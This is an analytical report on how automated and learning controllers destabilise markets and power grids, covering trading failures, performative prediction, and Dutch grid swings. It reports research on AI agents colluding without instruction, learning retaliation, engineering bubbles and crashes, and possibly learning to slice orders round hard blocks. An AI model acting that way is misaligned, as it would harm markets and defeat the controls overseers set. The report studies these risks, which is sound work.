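The American market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires brokers to reject orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that are too large, are priced too far from a sensible level or appear to be duplicates. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

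The European Commission's equivalent, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which Britain kept after leaving the EU, is more specific. It requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated person turns it back on. Firms must also be able to cancel any or all of their untraded orders immediately (a "kill function") and have monitoring that raises alerts within five seconds.

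| Limit | Knight Capital | Citigroup, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum order size | Little use, as the average trade was about 100 shares | A limit on the whole basket would have stopped the sale |
| Price limit | Knight had one, but it did not cover these orders | Suspended 8 orders worth $2.4 billion |
| Limit on repeated executions | Would have stopped the router early | Little use, as the fault was the size of the order |
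| Capital threshold | Would have stopped the router early | Any threshold below $189 billion would have stopped the sale |
| Kill function | Would have cancelled untraded orders, but the router would have sent more | The trader cancelled the orders after 14 minutes |

The most useful limit was different in each case. Knight's individual orders looked normal and only their running total was far too large, so it needed a limit on repeats. At 1,500 trades a second, even a generous limit of 10,000 repeats would have stopped the router in about seven seconds. Citigroup needed a limit on the value of a basket, because its basket was far too large before any of it had traded. The firm's New York desk had had a hard limit of this kind since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but Citigroup did not extend it to London until 11 days after the error.

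Automatic limits protect against a fast fault much better than a kill function, which someone has to decide to use. Knight's staff could see the position growing but could not quickly tell where it came from, and cancelling untraded orders would have achieved little unless they had also disconnected the router. At Citigroup, the trader noticed something wrong at 9:07 but needed several attempts to cancel the orders, and succeeded only at 9:10:30. If the algorithm sold at an even pace, about a quarter of the sales happened in those three and a half minutes.

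Both firms were already subject to rules of this kind. Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certificate less than five months before the failure, but it certified only that Knight had "processes" for complying, not that its controls complied. According to the SEC (2013), the resulting $12 million penalty was its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The two cases are good evidence both that simple limits would have worked and that firms may lack them even when rules require them.

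### Would the limits hold a learning system?

Neither case involved a learned controller. Power Peg was handwritten code, and Citigroup's algorithm divided orders according to a stock's usual trading volume, which is a fixed rule even though it uses past data. The cases cannot show how often a learned controller would fail in these ways.

These cases do show how a limit on orders can contain a faulty system. The limit acts on the system's output, so it works even if engineers cannot explain or predict that output, as is often the case with neural networks. Knight's account limit, had it been connected, would have stopped a neural network as surely as it would have stopped Power Peg.

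Still, such limits could be less effective against a learning system than against a fixed program. The European Securities and Markets Authority's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) warns that traders must not get round a hard block by slicing the blocked order into smaller ones. A program that learns by trial and error and is rewarded for completing orders could discover slicing without anyone intending it, because large orders fail and small ones go through. The briefing asks firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order, which would prevent this and would also have caught Knight's fault.

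Limits can also go out of date. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, Citigroup relaxed a control that suspended trading in a stock after a 5 per cent price move, raising the threshold to 15 per cent. Nobody reviewed the threshold until after the 2022 error, when the firm returned it to 5 per cent. Each time a model is retrained, its normal behaviour may change, and so may the right limit. ESMA acknowledges that the European trading rules do not specifically address AI, but suggests that firms treat retraining as a change that calls for new tests. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large change that nobody has tested.

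On a grid, switching equipment off is also risky, because disconnecting a battery that is supplying 200 MW creates a 200 MW shortage. Physical plant therefore needs protection that works independently of the controller and leaves the equipment in a safe state.

These limits apply to each firm separately, which is a more serious gap. Suppose each of the seven controllers that destabilised the example grid may order at most 50 MW per step. Each begins by ordering 30 MW, so the limit has no effect at first. It takes effect when the error passes 333 MW, because each controller orders 15 per cent of the error. The swings then level off at about 350 MW in each direction, well above the original 200 MW shortage, even though every controller stays within its limit. With more controllers, the same individual limit would allow larger swings.

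In the 2010 crash, the high-frequency traders' holdings stayed small throughout, so a limit on each firm's holdings would probably not have stopped any of them. Only someone who can see everyone's orders can limit the total, which is why exchanges have market-wide halts. The American and European rules for individual firms would have contained the runaway orders at Knight and Citigroup, but a group of AI controllers could comply with all of these rules and still become unstable.

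## Systems that learn from data they have changed

In a retraining loop, the model's rules change because each new version learns from data that the last version altered. Waddell & Reed's selling program and Knight's router, by contrast, followed the same rules throughout their failures.

Suppose a company sells forecasts of the evening electricity price to the owners of large batteries. When the forecast is high, the owners save their charge for the evening and all sell at once, so the price turns out low. The company retrains its model on the latest prices and forecasts a low price for the next evening. The owners then sell at other times, and the evening price turns out high. The forecasts may never become accurate, even though each one is reasonable given the data.

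### A forecast that moves the price

In the simplest version of this loop, each new forecast is the previous round's price. The price is 150 minus s times the forecast, where s is how far the price falls when the forecast rises by one. Suppose each battery fleet that uses the forecast adds 0.1 to s, so s is 0.5 with five fleets and 1.2 with twelve. The table shows the price in each round, starting from a forecast of 60.

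| Round | Five fleets | Twelve fleets | Twelve fleets, forecast averages the last two prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 78 | 78 |
| 2 | 90 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 3 | 105 | 82.3 | 69.4 |
| 4 | 97.5 | 51.2 | 74.5 |
| 5 | 101.3 | 88.5 | 63.7 |
| 6 | 99.4 | 43.8 | 67.1 |

With five fleets, the price settles at 100, where it matches the forecast. With twelve, the two would match at about 68, but the price swings from one side of that value to the other, each time landing 1.2 times as far away as before. By round 12 the price is below zero. The boundary between settling and growing swings is s = 1, or ten fleets.

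This is another form of the equation for controllers without delay. Each round multiplies the distance from the settling point by −s, just as a controller with a gain of 1 + s multiplies an error by −s. The limit of 1 on s is therefore equivalent to the limit of 2 on the controller's gain.

Economists have studied this pattern since the 1930s as the cobweb model. In the usual example, farmers plant according to last year's price, so high prices one year lead to a glut the next, and the glut leads to a shortage. The swings shrink if supply responds to price less strongly than demand does, and grow if it responds more strongly. Roozbehani and colleagues' model of real-time electricity pricing has a similar structure, with consumers in place of farmers.

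Averaging the last two prices is a simple remedy. In this example it raises the limit on s from 1 to 2, so the same twelve fleets settle at about 68. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves more generally that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems. However, a model trained on older data takes longer to adjust to a real change, such as the closure of a power station.

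### When repeated retraining settles

The price example has one number to learn. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when retraining settles for models with any number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. They call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it is about. Their result depends on three quantities:

- **Sensitivity (ε)** is how strongly the data respond to the model. If the parameters move by some distance, the data may shift by at most ε times that distance. The researchers measure the shift as the least work it would take to turn one heap of earth, shaped like the old data, into another shaped like the new data.
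- **Smoothness (β)** concerns the loss, the score of how wrong the model is, which training tries to minimise. The slope of the loss may change by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data. With a small β, slightly different data call for only a slightly different adjustment.
- **Strong convexity (γ)** means that the loss is shaped like a bowl that curves upwards by at least γ everywhere. Such a bowl has a single lowest point, and the steeper its sides, the less that point moves when the data tilt the bowl.

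Retraining converges to a single stable model if ε is less than γ/β. If one round of retraining moves the parameters by a distance d, the data shift by at most εd. This changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd, which moves its lowest point by at most βεd/γ. Each round therefore moves the model by at most εβ/γ times as much as the round before, and if this ratio is below 1, the movements shrink towards zero. The ratio is in effect the gain of the retraining loop. In the price example, with the usual squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 2 and ε is s, so the theorem gives exactly the limit of 1 for s.

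Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three conditions is missing. If the loss is a straight slope instead of a bowl, the best model lies at one edge of the permitted range, and a small shift in the data can send it to the opposite edge. In their example, the model jumps between 1 and −1 for ever, however low the sensitivity. In another example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining then produces 1, 0, 1, 0 without end, because no prediction is correct once people have acted on it. The German solar inverters that all disconnected at 50.2 Hz had a threshold of this kind.

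A model that stabilises as it is retrained may still produce bad results. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that overestimates a borrower's risk of default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's next round of data then appears to confirm the estimate. An engineer who checked only whether the forecasts matched the measurements would find nothing wrong.

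The theorem has two serious gaps when applied to infrastructure. It requires a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks generally don't have, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the conditions fails. The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. On a grid, the weather changes, owners install new equipment, and other companies retrain their own models, so a forecast that was safe in March may produce a very different response in November.

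But retraining can still settle when the condition is not met. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that retrains a credit-scoring model on about 18,000 records while applicants adjust three of their ten characteristics, such as how many credit lines they have open, to get a better score. When the bank updated its model in small steps, the model settled at low sensitivities, although none of these met the theoretical condition for that method, and never settled at high ones. The theorem's limit is therefore cautious, and instability may begin only well beyond it.

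### A controller designed for customers who react

Engineers can also design a controller from the start to handle data that change with its decisions. Lauand and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Online Feedback Optimization for Constrained Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, analyse one that sets the output of solar panels and the price incentives for customers. At each step it measures the result, calculates which small change in its commands would reduce the cost, and makes that change, without needing a full model of the equipment. It uses a handwritten optimisation rule, not a neural network, but it has the same problem as a retrained model because its prices change the demand it measures next.

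Like the guarantee for retraining, the guarantee for this controller requires the strength of the customers' response, multiplied by a smoothness constant, to be less than the curvature of the problem. If it is, and if the steps are small enough, the controller's average error stays within a known bound. The error comes from randomness, faulty measurements, changes in the target over time, and poor guesses about how hard it will be to satisfy the constraints. With smaller steps, the controller averages out more of the randomness but follows a moving target less closely, so tuning the step size cannot eliminate the error.

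Lauand and Dall'Anese tested the controller on a simulated virtual power plant, a group of separate devices managed as one power station. It had three solar units, three ordinary loads and three loads that responded to price, such as data centres. Over 10,000 steps, the controller stayed close to the stable point after an initial adjustment. The simulated customers reacted instantly and in proportion to the price, which is close to the easiest case for a controller.

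The simulation's settings also lie far outside the range that the theorem covers. With those settings, the theorem requires the response multiplied by the smoothness constant to be below 0.02, but the response alone is as high as 0.6 and the smoothness constant is greater than 1. The simulation is evidence that the method can work beyond its guarantee, but a grid operator that wanted the guarantee would need far less responsive customers or a different cost function.

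### Traders that learn to hold back

The discussion so far concerns a single learner. When several learn in the same market, each one's data depend on what the others have learned. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports the most detailed experiments on this, using simulated traders that learned by Q-learning, the standard trial-and-error method.

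In each period, two traders receive the true value of an asset, and each chooses one of 15 order sizes. A third participant places random orders, called noise. A market maker sets the price from the total orders, using what it has learned from the previous 10,000 periods, so the traders' orders move the price against them. Each trader is given the last price and the last and current true values. The trader keeps a table of 46,500 entries, each an estimate of what one order size earns in one situation, and adjusts one entry slightly after every trade. It usually picks the order size with the highest estimate but sometimes picks at random, less often over time.

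When two traders compete, both place large orders, which push the price towards the asset's true value and use up most of the profit. If both place smaller orders, they earn more in total, but either could gain by trading more. The algorithms could not communicate and were not told to cooperate. Across 1,000 sessions in a market with little noise, they still ended up about three quarters of the way from competition to a perfect cartel, with profits about 10 per cent above the competitive level.

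The traders had learned a form of retaliation. Dou and colleagues exposed it by disturbing the price with an unexpected order from the noise trader. The traders did not react when the disturbance was 0.25 per cent of a trader's usual order, but when it was 2.5 per cent or more, both switched to aggressive trading in the next period, by about the same amount whatever its size. The reaction was much weaker one period later. When the researchers removed the last price from what the traders could see, the extra profit disappeared, so the traders must have been using the price to detect each other's behaviour.

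The reaction to the 2.5 per cent disturbance is the result most relevant to stability. The price was further from normal one period after the disturbance than when it happened. The learned strategies had amplified a small random shock because both traders read the same price and responded in the same way. The effect then died away, so the price overshot briefly but did not oscillate more and more widely. Nobody had programmed the threshold or the joint reaction, and an engineer could not have found either by reading the code.

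In a very noisy market, the traders held back for a different reason. When a large order happens to lose a lot of money, the algorithm lowers its estimate of what such orders earn and rarely tries them again, so the estimate is never corrected. When a large order happens to do well, the algorithm keeps placing such orders until the estimate falls to a realistic level. Both traders therefore come to avoid large orders that would have been profitable, and each earns more because the other has made the same mistake. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

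Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires an agreement or intent. This is a fair complaint about the word, and Dou and colleagues concede that earlier researchers might not have counted the noisy case as collusion. But the label matters little for stability. In both cases the market became less liquid, meaning that an order of a given size moved the price further, and prices carried less information. Such a market is less able to absorb a shock.

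Early in training, when their opponents were still acting largely at random, the algorithms rated aggressive trading highly. They learned to trade less aggressively only after facing each other for a very long time. Adding traders weakened the effect, so the result for two traders may overstate what would happen in a market with dozens.

More recent experiments are more worrying. Goldstein (2026), one of the three researchers, told a European Central Bank forum about simulated traders that plan ahead instead of only reacting. They learn to push the price up together, which creates a bubble, and then to sell together, which causes a reversal that resembles a crash. This makes prices more volatile. The presentation supports the claim that learning traders can produce such crashes in a simulation, but it gives no magnitudes, so it doesn't show how large or frequent they would be.

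Newer algorithms may also need much less time to learn such behaviour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) simulated two firms that used a more modern learning method to set prices for competing products. The firms could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, whereas Dou and colleagues' traders needed between 20 million and 50 billion to settle. In 36 per cent of Frick's simulations, the firms had learned punishments severe enough to make undercutting unprofitable.

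### Language models follow the crowd less than people do

Trading agents built on large language models learn differently. They are trained before they start trading, mostly on text that people wrote, so they may have picked up human habits such as herding. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a US Federal Reserve study, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment with 32 finance professionals in London that Cipriani and Guarino had published in 2009.

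Eight traders take turns trading an asset worth either 0 or 100, and everyone can see the price and the earlier trades. Each trader receives a private signal about the asset's value that is right 70 per cent of the time. In the main version, the price adjusts fully to each trade, so following one's own signal always pays best. A trader who ignores the signal and copies the majority is herding.

Hansen and Lee gave the same task to four language models released in 2024 and early 2025: two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. Depending on the version of the experiment, the models followed their own signals in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. The models ignored their signals and traded on the history of other people's trades in 0 to 9 per cent of decisions, compared with about 20 per cent of the professionals'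 decisions. When the models did so, they tended to trade against the crowd.

Hansen and Lee also tested a variant in which herding was sometimes profitable, and told the models when it was. The models then herded some of the time, though still with a bias against it. This matters because a bank would presumably tune its agents for profit rather than use them unmodified.

The result is good evidence against the fear that language models will copy the crowd as much as people do, or more. It is much weaker evidence about correlated responses in general, because the experiment gave every trader an independent signal. With eight independent signals, all eight traders receive the wrong one about once in 15,000 rounds. If all eight read the same news report with the same model, they in effect share one signal, and all eight are wrong in three rounds out of ten. Neither case involves herding. Hansen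 and Lee make the same distinction and leave the risk of many firms using one model to other researchers.

Some of their own findings suggest that this risk is real. In one variant they called the good signal "red" and the bad signal "green", against the usual associations. The instructions defined both words clearly, yet the models made very few rational decisions. The labels might well confuse professionals too, but professionals make different mistakes from one another, while copies of a model are likely to make the same mistake at the same moment. Hansen and Lee also cite studies in which language models gave less varied answers than people and had a common preference for shares in large companies.

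*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review, explains that a well-designed market can produce sensible prices even if its traders are naive, but only if their errors are independent and so cancel out. Agents that run on the same model may share their errors. The review also describes simulated auctions in which language models acted as sellers. They were more inclined to collude when they could message each other, and the tendency varied between models. Instructions about oversight or urgency changed their behaviour, which is mildly encouraging because a firm can change an instruction much more easily than it can retrain a model.

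### What the official bodies expect

Several financial authorities have named correlated models as a risk to stability. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in 2024 that widespread use of AI could make firms' models more alike and markets more correlated. Hansen and Lee cite this concern alongside their own results. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in February 2025 that generative AI could lead to herding and concentrated risks, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025).

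In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee was similarly concerned that AI-based trading could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. It added that a model might learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. Goldstein's planning traders did something close to this in simulation when they learned to profit from bubbles and the reversals that follow.

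In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund said it expected AI to improve risk management and make markets more liquid in ordinary times, but also to make them faster and more volatile under stress. The crash of 2010 fits this pattern, when the fastest traders behaved much as they had on the days before. The IMF recommended that authorities review circuit breakers and the collateral that traders must post.

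These assessments identify plausible mechanisms, but none rests on a recorded crash caused by learning systems. They should carry weight as the judgement of people who see confidential data about firms, but they do not measure the risk. The finding that language models herd less than professionals contradicts them only where they use "herding" in the narrow sense. The main disagreement is over how alike the models and their data will be in practice. Ten firms with different models and different private data would probably make a market steadier than ten people who watch one another would. If those firms rented the same model and subscribed to the same news service, they could make the market more fragile, even if every agent reasoned better than the person it replaced.

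### From the laboratory to live trading

Goldstein argues that we can learn more about real markets from experiments on algorithms than from experiments on people, because students in a laboratory are only stand-ins for professional traders, while an algorithm in a simulation can be the same one a firm would use. This is a good argument about the participants, but it does not cover the market around them, which is very simple in these experiments.

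Dou and colleagues' two traders have exact information about the asset's true value, never run out of money and face the same conditions for millions of periods. Real firms compete with many others, have to estimate values and see conditions change within days. Hansen and Lee's agents trade one unit at a time for eight periods, and the researchers stress that they did not try to model a realistic market. The experiments can show that a behaviour is possible and why it arises, but their percentages should not be applied to a stock exchange or a power grid.

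Little is publicly known about learning systems in live trading. Dou and colleagues report that the SEC has approved a type of order on the Nasdaq exchange that uses reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning, and that leading hedge funds are adopting AI. Goldstein says that the data for a proper study of live markets are not readily available. An exchange's records show who traded and at what price, but not whether a person, a fixed rule or a learned one made the decision. Investigators might therefore not recognise the role of learning in a crash, so the absence of a crash known to involve learning systems is weak evidence that they are safe.

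Firms seldom let such systems learn from scratch in a live market, because every mistake costs money and learning is slow. In an electricity market that sets a price every quarter of an hour, learning over 20 million periods would take about 570 years. Even the 50,000 periods in Frick's simulations would take 17 months. According to Dou and colleagues, hedge funds often train their systems in simulated markets before using them in real ones.

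Training in a simulator makes the retraining loop slower and easier to supervise, since someone has to approve each new version. But a simulator built from past data models past traders and cannot include the systems that competitors are training at the same time. If several firms use similar simulators, their systems may learn similar responses before they interact, and the live market will be the first test of how they behave together. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) hypothesises that learning agents could come to collude in electricity trading too, without their owners intending or noticing it.

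## Power swings on the Dutch grid caused by reactions to a published price signal

Automatic reactions to a published price signal have caused power swings on the Dutch national grid. By 2024, batteries, wind farms and solar parks were at times switching together within minutes, turning a surplus of electricity into a shortage and then back into a surplus. This is the closest real case to the danger this report examines, because the equipment acted on both telemetry and prices. Netbeheer Nederland, the association of Dutch grid companies, described the problem in a proposal to the energy regulator on 26 March 2025 and mentioned no blackout.

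### How the imbalance price pays for help

Companies that produce or use a lot of electricity must declare a schedule, directly or through another firm, of the power they will put into or take from the grid in each quarter-hour. If they deviate from it, they pay or receive the imbalance price on the difference. The Dutch system operator, TenneT, derives this price from the prices of its balancing reserves, which are the generation, storage or demand it calls on to correct an imbalance. According to *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information* (Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb, 2026), TenneT takes the price it paid for automatic reserves in each four-second cycle and applies the most extreme one to the entire quarter-hour.

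Deviating from a schedule can be profitable. When the grid is short of power, a company that delivers more than it declared helps close the gap, and it receives the same high price that the companies causing the shortage pay. TenneT allows companies to do this deliberately and calls it passive balancing, also known as implicit balancing.

A surplus, by contrast, lowers the price, which can fall below zero. Suppose the price is −€200 per megawatt-hour, and a 10 MW solar park that has sold its output in advance switches off for a quarter of an hour. The park delivers 2.5 megawatt-hours less than it declared. It would normally have to pay for this shortfall, but at a negative price it receives €500 and keeps the proceeds of the original sale. A battery can also earn money by charging.

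To profit, a company has to know which way the grid is out of balance. TenneT publishes a table on its website, called *Balance delta*, and updates it every minute. The table lists how much reserve power TenneT has activated upwards and downwards, and the highest and lowest prices of the activated bids. Anyone can connect a battery's software to this data.

TenneT has good reason to encourage the practice, since it doesn't have to buy the megawatts that companies correct by themselves. Belgium changed its imbalance price in 2012 to reward helpful deviations, and within months greenhouse owners with about 500 MW of small generators began following the price without being asked. By 2024 Belgium had four and a half times as much wind and solar power, according to Tolstrup and colleagues, yet the operator's contracted reserves had stayed about the same. Implicit balancing may not be the only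 reason. Germany halved its reserves while its wind and solar capacity grew sixfold, even though it does not formally permit the practice. German companies appear to engage in it anyway, but researchers mostly attribute the German result to better forecasts and a very active short-term market.

### From surplus to shortage

The trouble starts when too many companies help at once. The numbers below are invented, but the steps follow Netbeheer Nederland's description.

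1. The sun is stronger than forecast, and the grid has a surplus of 300 MW.
2. TenneT orders its reserves to cut their output by 300 MW, which takes them up to five minutes. The price falls to −€200.
3. The activated power and the price appear in TenneT's table.
4. Solar parks switch off and batteries start charging, each without knowing what the others are doing. Within a minute or so, they have taken 800 MW off the grid.
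5. The surplus has become a shortage of 500 MW. The reserves are still holding their own output down, which makes the shortage as large as 800 MW.
6. TenneT orders the reserves to reverse and the price jumps. The solar parks and batteries switch back, and the next surplus begins.

The published signal makes this overshoot more likely because it shows how much reserve is activated, not the remaining imbalance. Reserves lag behind the imbalance, so the table can keep showing downward activation after the surplus has gone. This adds a delay that would remain even if TenneT published the table instantly. The Belgian operator, Elia, publishes the actual imbalance alongside its own corrections for this reason.

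The quarter-hour settlement is a second weakness. Companies are paid for the total energy they deliver in each 15-minute period, but supply and demand have to match from moment to moment. A battery can deliver 5 megawatt-hours by running at 20 MW for the whole quarter-hour or at 100 MW for the last three minutes, for the same payment. Waiting is safer for the owner because the price is more certain by then. Ten such batteries would add 200 MW if they all ran steadily and 1,000 MW if they all waited until the last three minutes. Tolstrup and colleagues report that batteries in Belgium can behave like this and that Elia, the Belgian grid operator, is considering limits on how fast they may change their output. Better data alone does not remove the problem, since Elia has published its imbalance data every few seconds since 2012.

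An overshoot also hurts the companies that caused it. If TenneT has to correct in both directions within one quarter-hour, without a steady trend either way, it applies "regulation state 2". TenneT explains that it cannot clearly say which direction was helpful in that state. Companies that delivered too little then pay the high upward price, and those that delivered too much get the low downward price. If the upward price were €300, the solar park that expected to receive €500 would owe €750.

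The penalty has discouraged participation to some extent, but it did not stop the swings. VEMW, which represents business users of energy, told a meeting about the proposal that some of its members had become less active because the rewards no longer justified the effort. But a company learns that a period was in state 2 only after it has acted, and the owner of a fast battery may still make a profit over many periods.

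### How strong the evidence is

Netbeheer Nederland backed its proposal with three sets of measurements. One graph shows the national imbalance swinging by about 1 GW between eight and ten o'clock one morning. Readings from four large sites show that they switched on and off very quickly during the same two hours. Because they switched at the same time, the association thought the weather was an unlikely explanation.

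The second measurement is how far each minute's imbalance is from the average for its quarter-hour. The typical gap grew from about 40 MW in November and December 2023 to about 60 MW in July and August 2024. The third is the share of quarter-hours in state 2, which reached 75 per cent (72 of 96) on extreme days.

The four sites are good evidence of a correlated response, but the graph cannot show what they were responding to. It may have been the balance delta, or another price or schedule that changed at the same moments. The increase from 40 to 60 MW is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares winter with summer. The fast switching happens mainly when surpluses push the downward price very low, and sunshine makes surpluses more common in July than in December. TenneT expected the swings to vary with the seasons.

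Even the companies that opposed the proposal agreed that the swings exist. Energie-Nederland, the trade association of energy companies, and Energy Storage NL, which represents storage firms, put the problematic swings at 1 to 1.5 GW within a few minutes and accepted that something had to be done.

A swing of 1 GW equals about a third of the reserve for the entire interconnected European grid. According to Netbeheer Nederland, the Dutch swings were big enough to affect the European frequency, and other operators had repeatedly complained to TenneT. The swings also disturbed the voltage. The association, which was arguing for a new rule, warned that in extreme cases they could create an emergency with far-reaching consequences. The swings had already affected more than prices, because they moved physical power faster than the reserves could follow.

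### Why later data might calm the grid

On 3 December 2024 TenneT began to publish the balance delta with a five-minute delay, as a temporary measure. This seems counterproductive, because in the one-line model of gain and delay, with one-minute steps, raising the delay from two minutes to five lowers the highest stable gain from about 0.62 to 0.28. If those were the real delays, the measure would help only if it cut the response to the signal by more than half.

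A five-minute delay might well lower the total gain, because cautious owners would respond with less power or not at all. A company earns the price of the quarter-hour in which it acts, and with the delay, readings from the last third of a quarter-hour arrive after it has ended. Older readings are also more likely to be wrong by the time owners act on them, so each attempt to help is more likely to end in paying instead of earning.

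TenneT told a meeting of grid users on 13 February 2025 that the swings had become somewhat smaller but were still larger than it could manage well. One would expect this if the response to the price signal had weakened slightly more than was needed to offset the added delay. One would also expect it in a Dutch winter, so ten weeks of data are not enough to determine how much the delay contributed.

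Other changes under consideration were for TenneT to publish the data every 30 seconds instead of every minute, to add a measure of how strongly the grid was swinging, or to stop publishing during a swing, much as an exchange suspends trading. Netbeheer Nederland rejected ending publication altogether. Without the published data, TenneT would have to buy far more balancing energy, which would tie up flexible equipment that the country also needs for other purposes.

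Energie-Nederland suggested the opposite remedy, which was for TenneT to publish the actual imbalance in real time so that companies would see the surplus disappear and hold back by themselves. TenneT agreed that this would work in principle, but feared that some companies would use the data to push the grid further out of balance when that suited them. It said it did not intend to publish this data.

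### A speed limit that depended on motive

The March 2025 proposal would have limited how fast equipment could change its power in response to the balance delta. Units of up to 500 MW could change by at most 20 per cent of their capacity a minute, and larger units by at most 100 MW a minute. A 100 MW battery, which can go from full charging to full discharging almost at once, would have needed ten minutes. Equipment that could not limit its rate of change would have had to stop responding to the signal.

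TenneT chose 20 per cent because its automatic reserves, which have five minutes to reach full power, move at that pace. It argued that if the market reacts faster than the reserves, they are always correcting an imbalance that has already changed, and their corrections reinforce the swings. TenneT had asked companies several times to observe the limit voluntarily. Some replied that they would not do so until the rules required it, because their competitors might ignore the limit.

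The two trade associations advised against the proposal. Their practical objection was that nobody knew exactly which companies were causing the swings, or how to prove that a change in power was a reaction to the balance delta. The rule exempted companies correcting their own schedules or following a grid operator's instructions, but meter readings look the same in all three cases.

They also doubted that the limit would work for long, and the arithmetic supports them. According to the trade publication Energymagz, which cites TenneT's monitoring report, 5 to 7 GW of batteries could be profitable in the Netherlands by 2030. If 5 GW of batteries responded together at 20 per cent a minute, they would shift 1 GW every minute without breaking the limit. If only a fifth of them responded, they would still shift 1 GW in five minutes. TenneT regarded the limit as a lasting solution because it matched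 the speed of the reserves, but it matched them only in percentage terms, so a market with ten times the capacity of the reserves could still move ten times as many megawatts a minute.

The associations objected more broadly that the rule treated speed as a fault. They called fast equipment "a feature and not a bug" and did not want batteries forced to behave like gas-fired power stations. They preferred a faster kind of reserve under the operator's direct control, like those in the Nordic countries and Britain. This would address the real weakness, because an operator that commands the batteries can divide the work among them. TenneT answered that the product they wanted helps steady the frequency but does little for the balance over several minutes, and that a new balancing product would need international agreement.

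The grid companies withdrew the proposal on practical grounds on 15 January 2026. Their withdrawal letter, Netbeheer Nederland's *Intrekken codewijzigingsvoorstel operationele maximale regelsnelheid* (2026), cites doubts about whether anyone could enforce or carry out the rule. In particular, the regulator, ACM, could not see how the grid companies would check that a unit was responding to the balance delta, although ACM had itself pressed TenneT about the swings in 2024.

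### What has changed since

According to the letter, a new, broader proposal on speed limits would follow during 2026, with more attention to enforcement. Meanwhile, other rules have dealt with the swings indirectly.

One rule makes TenneT hold enough reserves to absorb the swings. ACM's *Besluit van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt van 22 januari 2026* (2026), in force since 1 March, requires automatic reserves large enough to cover the gap between the one-minute and the 15-minute imbalance in all but the most extreme 1 per cent of cases. The growth from 40 to 60 MW was in the average gap, whereas this requirement depends on its extremes. If batteries make the swings larger, TenneT therefore has to contract more automatic reserves. Larger reserves can also adjust power by more megawatts a minute, so this should help, but it doesn't weaken the response that causes the swings.

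Netbeheer Nederland's *Codewijzigingsvoorstel schaarstebeprijzing onbalans en balanceringsenergie* (2026), a proposal from March, would change the price itself by raising the imbalance price when the reserves run out. It bases the surcharge on one-minute averages so that very brief swings do not trigger it. It would also give companies the one-minute average of the remaining imbalance close to real time, with the new publication duties starting in January 2028. TenneT had declined a similar request from Energie-Nederland a year earlier. A companion proposal, Netbeheer Nederland's *Codewijzigingsvoorstel publicatie* (2026), would end a different feedback loop, in which companies adjust their bids for reserve power after reading their competitors' published bids.

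TenneT has also added a high-resolution version of the balance delta to its data feeds for software developers. More frequent data would shorten one part of the delay, but it best suits the fastest equipment.

Owners of flexible equipment are under economic pressure to react faster. The Netherlands now shares automatic reserves with other countries through the European platform PICASSO, which flattens prices on average. Netbeheer Nederland observes that owners therefore have to earn more of their profit in ever shorter periods. Tolstrup and colleagues add that when reserves are shared, a price spike may reflect conditions abroad, so a battery that responds to it could unbalance a grid that was already balanced.

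NPO Radio 1's *Thuisbatterij oplossing voor netcongestie?* (2026) reports that, to relieve overloaded power lines, the Dutch cabinet wants many more large batteries and plans to pay households that let someone else control theirs at busy times. Such a scheme could steady the grid's balance if the controller staggers the batteries, but disturb it if the controller sends them all the same command.

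The estimate of 1 to 1.5 GW is almost two years old. The equipment, the reserves and the published data have all changed since then. Some of these changes would make the swings larger and others smaller, so the estimate is a poor guide to their size at the end of 2026.

### Fast and automatic, but not necessarily AI

The documents do not establish that AI was involved. They describe equipment that reacted quickly and automatically to a published price, and a one-line rule could do that by charging when the price is below zero and discharging when it is above €200. Tolstrup and colleagues note that data published every minute is useful only to companies with automated systems and can contribute to overshoots, but they do not distinguish fixed rules from learned ones. It is not known how many battery operators use learned trading software, or whether any of the four large sites did.

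Equipment can also act in sync without a price signal. According to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Mystery of 60-Second Fluctuations in Power Grids Solved*, a team led by Dirk Witthaut found that routine power checks by large batteries cause a brief spike in electricity demand every minute. Each check is presumably harmless alone, but many batteries run theirs at the same moment, which produces the spike.

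The Dutch case shows that the loop exists and rewards whoever reacts fastest. A learned controller trained to maximise profit would have the same incentive to react quickly. TenneT's delay in publishing data may have made such controllers more attractive, because late data gives an advantage to companies that can predict the imbalance themselves, and machine learning is well suited to that task. In Germany, where much of the information is published only afterwards, some companies already rely on advanced forecasting to do this.

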